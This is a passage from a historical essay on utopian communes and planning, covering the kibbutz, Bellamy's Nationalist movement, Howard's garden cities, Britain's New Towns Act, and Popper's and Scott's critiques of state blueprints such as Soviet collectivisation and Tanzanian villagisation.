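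Ruffle and Sosis avoided some of these problems by studying living people. In Israeli kibbutzim, which are communes with shared property, they anonymously paired members of the same kibbutz in a game about drawing on a common resource. Religious men who went to synagogue every day showed the most restraint. Religious men who went less often were no more cooperative than religious women, who have fewer duties of collective prayer under Judaism. This fits the theory, although cooperative men may simply be the ones who like going to synagogue. Secular kibbutz members still cooperated more than city residents who played the same game.

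### Did the blueprints cause the early failures?

Communities founded by followers of Owen and Fourier had unusually elaborate plans and lasted only a short time, even compared with other secular communes. The plans may have contributed, but both movements also had open admission, large debts and members who had never farmed. Average lifespans cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of the plans.

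The details of Fourier's blueprint can hardly explain why the phalanxes failed, since none came close to following them. Some had too little planning of any kind. The Clarkson association ended within nine months, and a writer in a Fourierist journal complained that its members had come "without plan or purpose".

Many religious communes regulated life in great detail. At Ephrata in Pennsylvania, founded in 1732, the brothers and sisters wore rough woollen habits and pulled their own carts. Thies's *The Success of American Communes* reports that their hallways were only twenty inches wide, to remind them that the way to eternal life is narrow. Ephrata lasted far longer than any phalanx, and among religious communes generally the stricter ones lasted longer. Detailed rules therefore don't in themselves make a commune fail. It may matter that members could obey a rule about clothing on the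 day they arrived, whereas Fourier's rules about work required a palace and 1,620 people.

The evidence against open admission is stronger. Horace Greeley, the newspaper editor who had promoted Fourier's system, wrote afterwards that such experiments drew some noble people along with scores of "the conceited, the crotchety, the selfish, the headstrong", who then insisted on running things. John Collins, who led a community at Skaneateles in New York, largely agreed. Both were disappointed men explaining their own failures, and by blaming the members they avoided blaming the idea. But people from rival communities independently gave the same explanation, and a century later Kanter found that 1960s communes that chose their members carefully tended to last longer.

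Money mattered too, though less consistently. Debt helped close several phalanxes, and secure property still seems to help, judging by the modern figures on land ownership. Yet New Harmony closed in two years despite Owen's fortune. Greeley pointed out that the Shakers had started with little property and were prosperous after sixty years. Poor communities could survive if their members were willing to live in poverty.

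The blueprints may still have done harm through the people they attracted. Fourier had promised attractive work and ten times the wealth. A recruit who believed this and found a log cabin, a mortgage and an old sawmill had good reason to feel cheated. One member of the Trumbull Phalanx in Ohio complained that some people had come expecting to live in idleness at the expense of those who had paid for the land. A vision that promised less might have attracted fewer people but kept a larger share of them. However, none of these studies measured what recruits had expected.

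### The kibbutz

The kibbutz is the best evidence that secular communes can last. Jewish settlers from Eastern Europe founded the first, Degania, in 1909. Ruffle and Sosis report that by 2003 there were about 270 kibbutzim with some 124,000 members, around 2 per cent of Israel's population, and all but 16 were secular. Owen's followers had argued about equal pay for two years before their community broke up, but under the traditional kibbutz rules a dishwasher and an eye surgeon received the same income, and the kibbutz paid for everyone's food, housing and electricity.

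The founders of kibbutzim were socialists, but they also lived in groups for practical reasons, and later members adapted the arrangements as circumstances changed. In the 1950s and 1960s, when farming no longer paid enough, kibbutzim borrowed money and opened factories. In the mid-1980s inflation and interest rates rose sharply, and many could not keep up with their debt payments. They began to charge households for electricity, travel and telephone calls, closed the communal dining hall in the evenings, and encouraged members to take jobs outside the kibbutz. A minority went further and paid people according to their work, and most kibbutzim have since done the same.

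Whether this counts as survival depends on what the vision was. A member who joined for equal incomes could say the kibbutz had failed and kept the name, while one who joined to live among friends on jointly owned property could say it had adapted. American communes made similar compromises. Even the Harmonists let members keep household gardens, and Thies, who studied 281 communes founded in America between 1683 and 1937, found that allowing some private property made success more likely.

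The kibbutzim also had help that American communes lacked. A national movement recruited members and provided land, and the government and the banks later wrote off part of their debt. Their record shows that a secular commune can last for a century if it revises its rules and has powerful supporters, but not how it would have fared with only one of these advantages.

### Whether a long life is a success

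Many scholars of these communities reject lifespan as a measure of success. For the Fellowship for Intentional Community's *The Value of Community* (2017), Deborah Altus describes interviewing people who had lived in communes in the 1960s and 1970s. How long they had stayed had little to do with how much it meant to them, and one man travelled many miles to talk about a group he had belonged to for a few weeks. Many had gone on to join food cooperatives or alternative schools. People willing to travel that far for an interview are not a random sample of former members, but their experience is a real result that a table of how long communities lasted leaves out.

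In the historian Donald Pitzer's theory of developmental communalism, communal living is one stage in the life of a movement, and the movement may outgrow it. The Amana colonies gave up communal living in 1932, which a table of lifespans would record as their end, but their church continues, the Amana Society still owns land collectively, and people there still bury their dead in order of death instead of in family plots.

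Pitzer's argument is persuasive about Amana, where the same institutions carried on under new rules. Pitzer also credits the communes of the 1960s with helping to move the world towards gender equality and interfaith dialogue, but that influence is as hard to establish as New Harmony's influence on public schools. If any later reform that resembles a commune's ideals counts as evidence of its success, it is hard to see how any commune could be judged a failure.

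Rubin, Willis and Ludwig (2019), in *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities*, tried to measure satisfaction instead. They wrote to more than 1,400 existing communities and got 215 usable replies, most from one spokesperson per community. Neither a community's age nor the number of commitments it required predicted satisfaction. Communities without a leader, where members had an equal say in decisions, scored 0.88 points higher on a ten-point scale. But all thirteen questions behind the scale were about how the community made decisions, so it is not very surprising that the decision-making structure mattered. The survey also could not reach communities whose members were so dissatisfied that they left.

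A reader of Altus's essay defended the older measure, lifespan, as perhaps the only standard that applies to every community. He argued that members would have no reason to abandon a community that still works for them, and that anyone starting a commune today should copy the Hutterites, who have lasted for more than four centuries. His argument is reasonable for communities that people can easily leave, but weaker where leaving means losing one's savings and family. A community can also outlive its purpose. The Harmonists, who were celibate, had about 1,800 members at their peak. By 1858 they were very rich but down to about 300 people, most of them old.

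## From novel to law: Bellamy and the garden city, 1888 to 1946

By the 1880s few reformers still expected a model village to convert a whole country. Two writers with detailed plans tried other methods. Edward Bellamy, a journalist in Massachusetts, put his plan into a novel, and his readers founded a political movement to carry it out. Ebenezer Howard, a shorthand writer in London who admired the novel, worked out what a new town would cost and looked for investors.

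### Bellamy's single employer

In Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), a rich young Bostonian falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in 2000. His host, Dr Leete, explains that companies kept merging until the nation took them all over and became the only employer. People study until they are 21 and then serve in an "industrial army" until they are 45. They do whatever their superiors assign for the first three years, then choose a trade. If too few people volunteer for mining, administrators shorten the miners' day until enough do. Everyone receives the same yearly credit on a pasteboard card, and clerks at the public stores mark off each purchase.

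New Harmony's members had quarrelled about what each person's work was worth. Bellamy's variable working day is a clever answer because it relies on the workers' own choices. He was much less careful about power. Leete says that parties and politicians have disappeared, and that officials are honest because they have nothing to gain from corruption. Serving members of the industrial army have no vote for its commander, and anyone who escaped service would have "no possible way to provide for his existence". Leete also says that the change involved no violence, because by then everybody wanted it. Bellamy describes shopping in 2000 in detail but explains almost nothing about why the owners of the railways gave them up.

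The novel sold fewer than 10,000 copies in 1888 but later sold hundreds of thousands, according to the University of Groningen's introduction to an excerpt. Other writers followed, and Engelsberg Ideas' *Why utopias still matter* counts about 200 utopian books published between 1887 and 1895.

### The Nationalist clubs

Bellamy's followers called themselves Nationalists because they wanted to nationalise industry. Twenty-five people came to the first regular meeting of their Boston club in December 1888. By 1891 there were about 162 clubs, 65 of them in California, although the movement's magazine claimed that more than 500 had formed. Most members were professionals such as doctors, teachers and clergymen. Half the members of the first Boston club were Theosophists, who believed in reincarnation and universal brotherhood. At first the clubs gave lectures and kept out of politics.

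That changed in 1890, when Nationalists in Rhode Island ran candidates for state office. In January 1891 Bellamy started a weekly paper, the *New Nation*, to turn the movement into a political force. The Nationalists wanted the federal government to start by taking over railways, telegraphs, telephones and coal mines, and cities to take over gas, electricity and streetcars. Bellamy did not ask voters for an industrial army. The People's Party, or Populists, a new party built mainly by indebted farmers, also wanted public railways and telegraphs. So many Nationalists joined it that their own clubs emptied. The *New Nation*, which never had more than about 8,000 paying subscribers, closed in February 1894, and by 1896 nearly all the clubs had gone.

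Their best-documented effect on the law is small. Boston Nationalists campaigned for a Massachusetts act of 1891 that allowed towns to run their own gas and electricity works. The Populists' demand for public railways is weaker evidence of Bellamy's influence, because the Knights of Labor, a large workers' organisation, had made the same demand in 1884, four years before the novel appeared.

Later admirers claimed much more for *Looking Backward*. In 1935 the philosopher John Dewey and the historian Charles Beard each ranked it second only to Marx's *Capital* among the most influential books of the previous fifty years. Arthur Morgan, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, published a biography of Bellamy in 1944 and drew parallels between the novel and President Roosevelt's New Deal. Some New Dealers had certainly read the novel, but the parallels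 don't show that it influenced them. The parallels are also loose, since Roosevelt's old-age pensions depended on past earnings, while everyone in Bellamy's Boston had the same income.

### Replies from Morris and Wells

William Morris, the English designer and socialist, reviewed the novel in 1889 and disliked it. He thought Bellamy had imagined a vast drilled army and had worried about incentives to work when people could enjoy the work itself. Morris wanted units of government small enough for every citizen to feel responsible for the details. He also thought such books were dangerous because readers who liked Bellamy's future might treat it as a set of rules, while readers who hated it might reject socialism because of it.

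Morris then wrote *News from Nowhere*, which Standard Ebooks calls a direct response to Bellamy's novel. Morris's future England has no money and no central government. Neighbours settle public questions at local meetings, people make hay because they enjoy it, and the Houses of Parliament store manure. Unlike Bellamy, Morris gave a long chapter to the transition, which includes a massacre in Trafalgar Square and a civil war. He was therefore franker about the harm the change could cause, though no more convincing about how the new society would work. It took both books to show socialists how much they disagreed about machinery and central control.

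In *A Modern Utopia* (1905), H. G. Wells argued that earlier utopias were perfect and therefore finished, and that nobody who had read Darwin could believe in a society that had stopped changing. He said a modern utopia had to be "not static but kinetic", one hopeful stage in a long series. His world state owned the land and the sources of energy but left room for private business and experiment. To direct these changes, Wells reserved nearly all important public offices for the samurai, a voluntary order who lived by a strict rule. His design allowed plans to change but gave people outside the order no way to remove their rulers.

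### Howard's garden city

Howard read *Looking Backward* soon after it came out and helped get it published in Britain. By 1898, when he published his own plan, he had abandoned Bellamy's idea of a single employer. The revised edition, *Garden Cities of To-morrow* (1902), describes a town of 30,000 people on 1,000 acres, in the middle of a 6,000-acre estate where another 2,000 people would live and farm. The town has a central park, a glass arcade for shops, schools along an avenue 420 feet wide, and factories beside a railway at the edge. Howard called this layout "merely suggestive" and expected the builders to depart from it. He was firmer about keeping the farmland. When the town was full, its people would start another town beyond the fields instead of building on them.

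The rise in the value of the land would pay for all this. Howard noted that £4 a year was a very high rent for an acre of farmland, while an acre in parts of London could bring in £30,000. The difference came from the presence of a large population, but the landowner collected it. If trustees bought farmland before anyone moved there, the residents could keep the increase. His calculation runs as follows:

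- The estate costs £240,000, at £40 an acre. Investors lend the money at 4 per cent, so the interest is £9,600 a year.
- The trustees set aside another £4,400 a year to repay the loan over thirty years.
- The 32,000 residents pay £64,000 a year in rent, or £2 each, and this replaces local taxes as well.
- That leaves £50,000 a year for roads, schools, parks and other services. Once the loan is repaid, the other £14,000 is free for things like old-age pensions.

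Howard's sums are consistent. At 4 per cent, £4,400 a year grows to about £247,000 in thirty years, and he estimated that people elsewhere in England paid about £4 10s a head for ground rent and local taxes. The plan was weakest at the start, when the estate would earn £8,000 from its existing tenants and owe £14,000. The trustees would also have to borrow again for roads and drains, so the plan depended on how quickly new residents came.

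Howard had also studied why earlier colonies failed. At Topolobampo, an American colony in Mexico, members could work only for the colony's departments, so those who distrusted the managers had to leave, and many did. In the garden city, people could work for anyone, and Howard hoped that existing firms and societies would move in whole. He wanted to build one town first. Reformers would ask Parliament for power to buy land compulsorily only if that town succeeded, just as the railway companies had asked for such power after building their first short lines.

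### Letchworth and Welwyn

Howard's supporters formed a company, First Garden City Ltd, which began building at Letchworth, north of London, in 1903. Its stated purpose, quoted in vLex's *Letchworth Garden City Corporation Act 1962* (1962), was to follow Howard's scheme "or any modification thereof". The first modification was that the company owned the land, whereas Howard had wanted trustees to hold it for the residents. Shareholders could receive no more than 5 per cent a year, and the directors were to spend any further profit on the town.

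For years the company had no profit to spend. Investors were slow to come forward, and it paid no dividend until 1913. To attract builders and manufacturers, the directors mostly granted ordinary 99-year leases at fixed rents, although Howard had wanted rents to follow land values. Leaseholders could therefore keep the increase in land value for most of a century, when it was supposed to pay for the schools.

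The layout was easier to copy. Raymond Unwin, one of Letchworth's two architects, also planned Hampstead Garden Suburb in London, which had neither its own industry nor a belt of farmland. In 1906 Parliament allowed the suburb's builders to ignore local rules on street width in cul-de-sacs of up to 500 feet. *HGS Act 1906* (1998), a page of local history, calls this law the foundation stone of the first Town Planning Act, passed in 1909. That probably overstates its influence, because reformers also cited German towns that already planned their own extensions.

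Howard bought the land for a second town, Welwyn, at auction in 1919, before he had the money to pay for it. The Welwyn company limited its dividends too, but dropped the limit when it refinanced in 1934. By 1939 Welwyn had about 15,000 people out of a planned 50,000, and Letchworth had fewer than 18,000 out of a planned 35,000.

### The New Towns Act

Official committees recommended more garden cities in 1921, 1934 and 1940, with little result. Then bombing destroyed large parts of London, and the Labour government elected in 1945 decided to move people out of the city. Hansard (1946), the official report of Parliament, records that Lewis Silkin, the planning minister, traced the idea of new towns back to Thomas More's *Utopia* when he introduced the New Towns Bill.

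Silkin called Letchworth and Welwyn admirable experiments that had fallen short because they lacked money and the power to make landowners sell. He estimated that each new town would cost the public about £19 million, which no private association could raise. He rejected an advisory committee's suggestion that such associations or local councils might sometimes build the towns. The *New Towns Act 1946* provided only for corporations whose members the minister appointed.

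| | Howard's plan, 1902 | Letchworth, from 1903 | New Towns Act, 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Trustees for the residents | Company with limited dividends | Corporation appointed by the minister |
| Buying the land | By agreement | By agreement | By compulsion if necessary |
| Money | Loans at about 4 per cent | Shares and loans | Government loans, £50 million at first |
| Control of the estate | Board answerable to residents | Company directors | Corporation, under the minister's directions |
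| Gains from rising land values | Local services | Leaseholders, shareholders up to 5 per cent, then the town | Corporation, with any final surplus going to the Treasury |
| Planned population | 32,000 | 35,000 | 30,000 to 60,000 in each town |

The government kept single ownership of the land, limited size, local jobs and easy access to the countryside. It also kept most land on leases of no more than 99 years, but it dropped ownership by the residents. Silkin meant to hand each finished town's property to the local council, but in 1959 Parliament decided to give it to a national commission. Stanley (2019), in a thesis on the two kinds of town, counts ownership among their fundamental differences and argues against using the names interchangeably. Silkin might have agreed, since he told the Commons he hoped the term "garden city" had been decently buried.

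Compulsory purchase also meant that landowners could not refuse to sell, whereas Howard's trustees would have needed a willing seller. At Stevenage, the first site, Silkin started work under older powers, and Hansard shows that the day before the debate he refused to wait for Parliament to discuss the bill. Residents put up signs reading "Silkingrad" and challenged the scheme in court, losing in 1947. The act did require corporations to offer displaced people somewhere suitable to live, so far as practicable.

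With these powers, the government built on a far larger scale than Howard's companies ever had. By December 1954 there were fourteen new towns, and ministers were asking to raise the available funding from £150 million to £250 million (Hansard, 1954). A later minister expected the towns in England and Wales to hold over half a million people by the mid-1960s (Hansard, *New Towns Bill*).

### Why Howard's plan got further

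Howard's supporters could try his plan on one estate, but Bellamy's depended on the nation being the only employer. A single town could hardly abolish money while it bought its flour from outside. Some of Bellamy's admirers tried anyway, founding the Equality Colony in Washington State in 1897. They hoped to convert first the state and then the continent, but the colony broke up in 1907.

The garden cities were useful trials partly because their shortcomings showed Silkin what to change. At Welwyn the company had to build a store itself because no shopkeeper would, so Silkin gave the corporations power to build whatever was missing. The railway there divided workers from the middle class, so he asked planners to mix them. But the two garden cities were only half filled, and they did not prove that twenty government towns would fill up. Silkin inferred that they had lacked money and compulsion,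 and he committed the government to a large programme before anyone had tested this inference.

Howard also gave investors figures they could check, which Bellamy never did. But he depended on those investors, and they could bargain over the terms. Government money ended that dependence but put the minister in charge.

Bellamy's and Howard's plans both entered the law in pieces. A town could own its gasworks without adopting Bellamy's industrial army, and a builder could use Howard's cul-de-sac layout without giving up any land. The Saint-Simonians' railways had similarly outlived their attack on inheritance. Community ownership was the hardest part of Howard's plan to keep, because landowners, shareholders and the Treasury each had a reason to want the gains for themselves.

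The garden city model came closest to surviving at Letchworth, though only after Parliament intervened. A property company bought control of First Garden City Ltd in 1960, and the local council sought an act of Parliament to get the estate back. The act, passed in 1962, transferred the estate to a public corporation. According to the Letchworth Garden City Heritage Foundation, another act in 1995 transferred the estate, by then worth £56 million, to the foundation, a charity that still manages it for the town.

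## State plans and the case against blueprints, 1917 to the 1990s

In 1946 the British government could force landowners at Stevenage to sell, but residents could still take the minister to court and vote his party out. Several other twentieth-century governments carried out much larger plans without either check. Karl Popper left Austria the year before Hitler annexed it. In New Zealand during the Second World War, he wrote what he called his war effort, the best-known case against such plans.

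### Popper's argument

Popper thought that anyone who believes a government should first decide what the ideal society looks like, and then work out how to reach it, will end up using force. That belief sounds like common sense because it rests on the idea that an action is rational if it serves an aim. Popper's argument against it, pieced together from *Utopia and Violence* and his wartime books, has five steps.

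1. Science cannot choose the end state. No experiment will show whether a society should care more about equality or about adventure. People who disagree about the ideal are therefore like members of rival religions, and argument will not always reconcile them.
2. The aim has to stay fixed. Rebuilding a society takes generations, and if the aim changes halfway, the sacrifices made so far may have led in the wrong direction. But people change their minds, especially during an upheaval, so the planners must stop them from doing so.
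3. Wholesale change has effects that nobody can trace. If a government reorganises farms, prices and schools in the same year and the harvest fails, it cannot tell which change was to blame. It then has to improvise, which Popper called "unplanned planning".
4. Critics become obstacles. A government that dealt with every complaint would never finish, so it stops listening, and it no longer hears about its mistakes.
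5. Force follows. The planners suppress their rivals, and when real people do not suit the new institutions, they try to remake the people.

Popper's alternative was piecemeal engineering. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes reformers who change one institution at a time, compare the results with what they expected, and adjust. They may draw up blueprints, but only for single institutions such as unemployment insurance or an arbitration court. They aim to remove a known evil, because people find it easier to agree that hunger is bad than to agree on what a perfect society would be. Such reforms could be ambitious, and one of Popper's examples was a guaranteed minimum income for everybody.

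The argument is strong against plans that cover everything and cannot change, but weaker against other plans, because its last step does not follow from the first without the second. Democracies regularly vote, and vote again, to choose between aims that science cannot rank. Ebenezer Howard, who called his town layout "merely suggestive", had a blueprint without a fixed aim of this kind. The philosopher Leszek Kołakowski drew a similar line in his 1982 Tanner Lecture, *The Death of Utopia Reconsidered*. He declined to call technological fantasies utopian unless they promise an ultimate solution to the human predicament.

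The two kinds of reform can also be hard to tell apart while they are happening. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when Popper wrote his wartime books he classed at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. He thought the Russian revolution had been progressive, and the worst facts about Soviet rule were not yet widely known. If Popper could misjudge the Soviet Union, his distinction is not much use for warning people about a reform already under way.

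### Hayek on knowledge and Berlin on values

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that even if everyone agreed on the aim, a central planner could not reach it, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A shipper knows which steamers are leaving port half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. Much of this knowledge is out of date within a day, and statistics lose it because they lump together things that differ in place and quality.

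Hayek thought prices let people use one another's knowledge without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin goes up, and manufacturers thousands of miles away use less tin without having heard of the mine. He therefore saw the dispute as being about whether one authority should plan for everyone or many people should each plan for themselves, rather than about whether to plan at all.

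In *We can work it out*, the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander (2024) gives an example of how Soviet planning went wrong. Planners judged factories partly by how much raw material they used, so the factories made heavier chandeliers, until some were in danger of pulling down the ceiling. Alexander also points out a gap in Popper's reasoning. Popper wrote that we *cannot* have the knowledge to rebuild a society, but his only reason was that nobody had enough practice. Seventy years of Soviet planning provided that practice, and Alexander considers its failure better evidence for Popper's conclusion than Popper had.

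Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas at Oxford, had a more basic objection. "Where ends are agreed, the only questions left are those of means", he wrote in a passage quoted at the head of *Popper's Proposal for Piecemeal Social Engineering*, a study from Leiden University. Experts could settle those questions. But Berlin believed that ends never fully agree, even within one person. Liberty, equality, justice and mercy are all good, yet more liberty often means less equality, and more justice less mercy. If he was right, no society can fully realise every good, even in principle, and someone who expects one to do so may accept any sacrifice to get there. His objection does not rule out blueprints whose planners acknowledge what they are giving up.

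### Scott's four conditions

Popper named few actual planners. The political scientist James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), studied some of the worst cases and concluded that a full-scale disaster needs four things together:

- a simplified administrative order, such as standard plots and registers that let officials see and rearrange a society from the centre
- "high modernism", Scott's name for an uncritical faith that experts can design social life scientifically
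- an authoritarian state willing to use force to carry out the design
- a society too weak to resist, often after war, revolution or economic collapse

The table compares three of his cases: the Soviet Union's forced merger of peasant farms, Tanzania's relocation of its rural population into villages, and Brasília, the capital Brazil built on an empty plateau.

| | Soviet collectivisation, 1929–34 | Tanzanian villages, 1973–76 | Brasília, from 1957 |
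|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified order | Mostly a result, not a starting point | Yes | Yes |
| Faith in design | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authoritarian state | Yes | Yes, but a weak one | Not until 1964 |
| Society unable to resist | Only after the state had broken it | In poorer regions | No |
| People moved or harmed | Millions dead, about 1.8 million deported in 1930–31 | At least 5 million moved | Tens of thousands of squatters moved in 1971 |

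### Soviet collectivisation

During the revolution, Russian peasants seized the landlords' estates and divided them up. The Bolsheviks accepted this for the time being, but they expected large mechanised farms to replace the small ones. Many American engineers shared their enthusiasm. In December 1928, three American specialists spent two weeks in a Chicago hotel room planning a 500,000-acre Soviet wheat farm. The resulting farm, near Rostov-on-Don, was an economic failure.

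Stalin ordered full collectivisation in late 1929 and sent 25,000 party members from the towns to enforce it. In one district, twelve agronomists spent twenty days planning a farm that did not exist yet, without visiting the fields. In another, officials divided 80,000 hectares into 32 equal squares on a map, ignoring the villages, rivers and swamps. Peasants slaughtered animals rather than hand them over, and the country lost more than half its livestock. In 1931 the state took about 63 per cent of the harvest, and a great famine followed.

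Estimates of the deaths vary widely. Scott gave a range from 3 or 4 million to more than 20 million, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives about 10 million. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, using Soviet archives, estimated in *The Years of Hunger* (2004) that the famine alone killed 5.5 to 6.5 million people.

Two of the four conditions fit this case awkwardly. The state had no simplified order to work with, since it lacked reliable land records and had barely any party members in the villages, so it used the collective farms to create one. The fourth condition, a prostrate society, was a result of the government's violence against the villages. Scott himself says that the revolution had left villages more able to resist than before, and that the government attacked them partly for that reason.

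The new farms did not raise yields, which for many crops stagnated for half a century. They grew wheat fairly well, because wheat needs little attention between sowing and harvest. Most fruit, vegetables and eggs came from the tiny private plots that members still worked for themselves, much as Hayek would have predicted.

### Tanzania's villages

Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, wanted farmers to live in villages so that the government could provide schools, clinics, clean water and tractors. At independence about 11 million of the 12 million rural people lived scattered across the countryside. He called the new settlements *ujamaa* villages, meaning socialist cooperatives, and at first insisted that nobody could create them by compulsion.

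Young party activists in the remote south-west had already begun setting up communal villages in 1960, and the Ruvuma Development Association eventually had fifteen of them. Nyerere held one up as a model. Then the authorities ordered every family there to grow an acre of tobacco, and the villagers protested that it took too much work and made no money. In 1968 the ruling party banned the association and seized its property.

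Elsewhere few people volunteered, and in December 1973 Nyerere made village life compulsory. Soldiers and militia loaded families onto lorries and often burned their houses so that they could not go back. In an earlier trial, planners had allowed one day to plan each village, and now they had even less time. Officials preferred sites along main roads because they were easy to inspect, and about 60 per cent of the new villages stood on dry land unsuitable for permanent farming.

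Scott blames the campaign for the huge food imports of 1973 to 1975, which Nyerere reckoned cost as much as buying a cow for every family. The campaign can hardly explain all of the imports, because they began before most of the moves, and there was also a drought.

The evidence for the fourth condition is better here than in the Soviet case, because the condition varied within one country. The government largely left the rich coffee districts around Kilimanjaro alone. People there already lived close together and earned foreign currency, and many civil servants came from those areas. In poorer districts, people who could not stop the removals did as little work as possible on the communal fields. The government was not prepared to use Stalin's methods to make them work harder, and communal farming largely collapsed.

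### Brasília

President Juscelino Kubitschek promised Brazilians "fifty years of progress in five" and made a new capital, Brasília, his main project. The state owned the whole site. Lúcio Costa won the design competition in 1957 with rough sketches, and Oscar Niemeyer designed the public buildings. They grouped similar flats into blocks of 1,500 to 2,500 residents, each with its own primary school, and separated homes from offices and shops. The first residents had plenty of green space and no traffic jams, but they missed street corners. They coined the word *brasilite* for the effect the place had on them.

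The planners had assumed that more than 60,000 workers would build the city and leave. Instead, the workers occupied land nearby, organised, and demanded services and legal title. By 1980, three quarters of the population lived in settlements the plan never included, while the planned city had less than half of its intended 557,000 people.

Brasília was a disappointment, but it did far less harm than a famine, and it fits Scott's scheme only as a contrast. Brazil had the faith in design that Scott describes, but when construction began it also had elections, and politicians wanted the squatters' votes. The army took power in 1964, and in 1971 the authorities moved tens of thousands of squatters to Ceilândia, a new settlement well away from the centre. This weakens Brasília as evidence that democracy protects people from such plans. The plan was also less dangerous from the start because the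 city was built on an empty plateau, where design mistakes would not destroy anyone's harvest.

### Did the vision cause the harm?

Stalin needed grain to feed the cities and pay for imported machinery, but he offered peasants about a fifth of the market price. Historians who disagree about much else agree that collectivisation was mainly meant to take the grain. One could conclude that the vision of modern farming did not drive the policy.

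An earlier episode supports this view up to a point. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks took grain by force without collectivising, as the tsar's officials had done during the First World War. Hunger and disease in 1921 and 1922 killed nearly as many people as the world war and the civil war combined. Requisitioning was therefore deadly even without a blueprint for collective farms.

But in 1921 the government backed down and let peasants trade again, whereas in the 1930s it pressed on through a famine. When the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov wrote to Stalin that peasants along the Don were close to starving, Stalin answered that they were waging a "quiet" war against Soviet power. His reply closely matches Popper's fourth step. The vision probably made retreat harder, since the party regarded the collective farm as the future of agriculture and kept it for another half-century despite poor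 yields. But the farms also gave the state control of the countryside, so a ruler who cared nothing for socialism might have kept them too.

The vision explains more in Tanzania. Nyerere was not fighting a war over grain, and the resettlement campaign cost his government money. Juma Mwapachu, an official who helped to run it, wrote that the state had to act as a "father" and choose a better life for its people. This was clear overreach, but the belief behind it was older than Nyerere's socialism. British colonial officials had tried similar schemes, and a 1961 World Bank report accepted that coercion might be necessary if persuasion failed. Devotion to the vision also does not easily explain why the party destroyed the Ruvuma villages when the villagers would not take orders, since those villages were the closest thing to the vision in the country.

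The vision seems to have determined what officials built and let them believe they were helping, while the number of people who suffered depended on how much force the officials could use. Scott takes much the same view in a passage reprinted in *Excerpt from Seeing Like a State*, where he writes that utopian aspirations are not dangerous in themselves but become so when rulers with no commitment to democracy hold them.

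His evidence cannot establish that all four conditions are necessary, because he picked cases that had gone wrong. He cut a chapter on the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American government experiment in regional planning, to keep the book short. That democratic case would have been a useful comparison, as would Taiwan, where a dictatorship redistributed land to tenant farmers in the early 1950s without a famine. The Taiwanese plan left each family to run its own farm, which suggests that it matters a great deal whether a plan replaces local knowledge or relies on it.

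### Societies without images of the future

The sociologist Karl Mannheim worried about what would happen if people stopped imagining better societies. In *Ideology and Utopia* (1929), he used "utopian" for ideas that go beyond the existing order and tend to break it when people act on them. He thought that a society without such ideas would become static. Its members might control their surroundings more than any earlier generation, but they would lose the will to shape history and eventually the ability to understand it. Popper regarded Mannheim, who later called for large-scale planning, as one of his main opponents.

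Fred Polak, a Dutch sociologist who had survived the German occupation in hiding, tried to support a similar claim with evidence. *The Image of the Future* (1955) surveys Western history from the ancient world onwards and argues that cultures flourish while their images of the future are hopeful, and decline soon after those images fade. He feared that post-war Europe had run out of hopeful images.

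The pattern may be real, but it doesn't show that hopeful images cause societies to rise. People in a rising society have good reason to be hopeful, and people may stop writing utopias when they notice that things are getting worse. Polak could also measure an image's strength only by the books and art that a culture left behind, and successful cultures leave more. The Soviet Union of the 1930s was full of official pictures of a bright future, so even if hopeful images are necessary, they are clearly not enough.

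### Why piecemeal reform still needs a direction

A more practical objection to Popper is that reformers need some idea of a better society to decide what to do first. He told them to start with the most urgent evil, but people who agree that poverty and pollution are both bad may still disagree about which to tackle first. William MacAskill has made a related reply. Popper partly allowed for this need. In a passage quoted by Econlib, he says that a piecemeal engineer may cherish ideals about society "as a whole", so long as he does not try to redesign it as a whole.

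Small steps can also leave a society short of the best policies available. Alexander pictures every possible combination of policies as a point on a landscape, where a higher point means a better society. Reformers who only take small steps uphill will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if a mountain stands across the valley. Sweden could not have switched to driving on the right in 1967 through a series of small improvements, because a country in which some drivers have switched is worse off than one in which none have. Alexander concludes that Popper offered a false choice, since reformers can redesign a group of connected policies without rebuilding everything.

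American health care may be such a dead end. The economists Amy Finkelstein and Liran Einav, whose book the Econlib article discusses, describe a system built up through patches, each of which created problems for the next to fix. They want to start again. The article accepts their history but doubts their remedy, because governments get slow and misleading feedback about social policy whether reforms are small or large. This is also a problem for Alexander's landscape. The Swedes could see that driving on the right worked in neighbouring countries, but Soviet planners led people down into the valley without knowing whether there was a mountain on the other side.

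In *Beyond Capitalist Realism*, Luke Goode and Godhe think it unrealistic to deal with environmental problems by keeping present institutions and softening their side effects one at a time. They also point out that the free-market policies that spread from the 1980s began as a utopian blueprint, drawn up in Chicago and at Mont Pèlerin, the Swiss village where Hayek gathered like-minded scholars in 1947. Two years later Hayek, the leading critic of central planning, wrote that liberals lacked a utopia of their own and should learn from the socialists' courage in having one. He too wanted a long-range vision, but one of general rules rather than output targets.

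### Utopia as a method, and real utopias

The British sociologist Ruth Levitas proposed using utopias without treating them as plans. In *Utopia as Method* (2013) she divides the work into three parts. "Archaeology" means identifying the idea of a good society implicit in an ordinary political programme. A party that promises full employment, for example, may be assuming that a good life consists mainly of paid work. "Ontology" asks what kind of people that society would need and produce. "Architecture" means describing an alternative in enough detail for others to criticise it, then revising it.

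None of this requires power over anyone, and it uses detail as Amodei recommends, to give critics something to attack. Popper's argument hardly applies to it. Its weakness is that readers can find only the faults they can imagine. Nobody reading about Nyerere's villages, for example, would have learned how far each family would have to walk to its fields.

Erik Olin Wright, an American sociologist, looked for ideals that people had already put into practice. In *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010), he argued that a proposal should be desirable, viable (able to keep working once in place) and achievable from where we are now. He thought most utopian writing dealt only with desirability. His examples include the Mondragon cooperatives in Spain, where workers own the firms, and the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, where from 1989 residents' assemblies helped decide how the city spent its investment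 budget.

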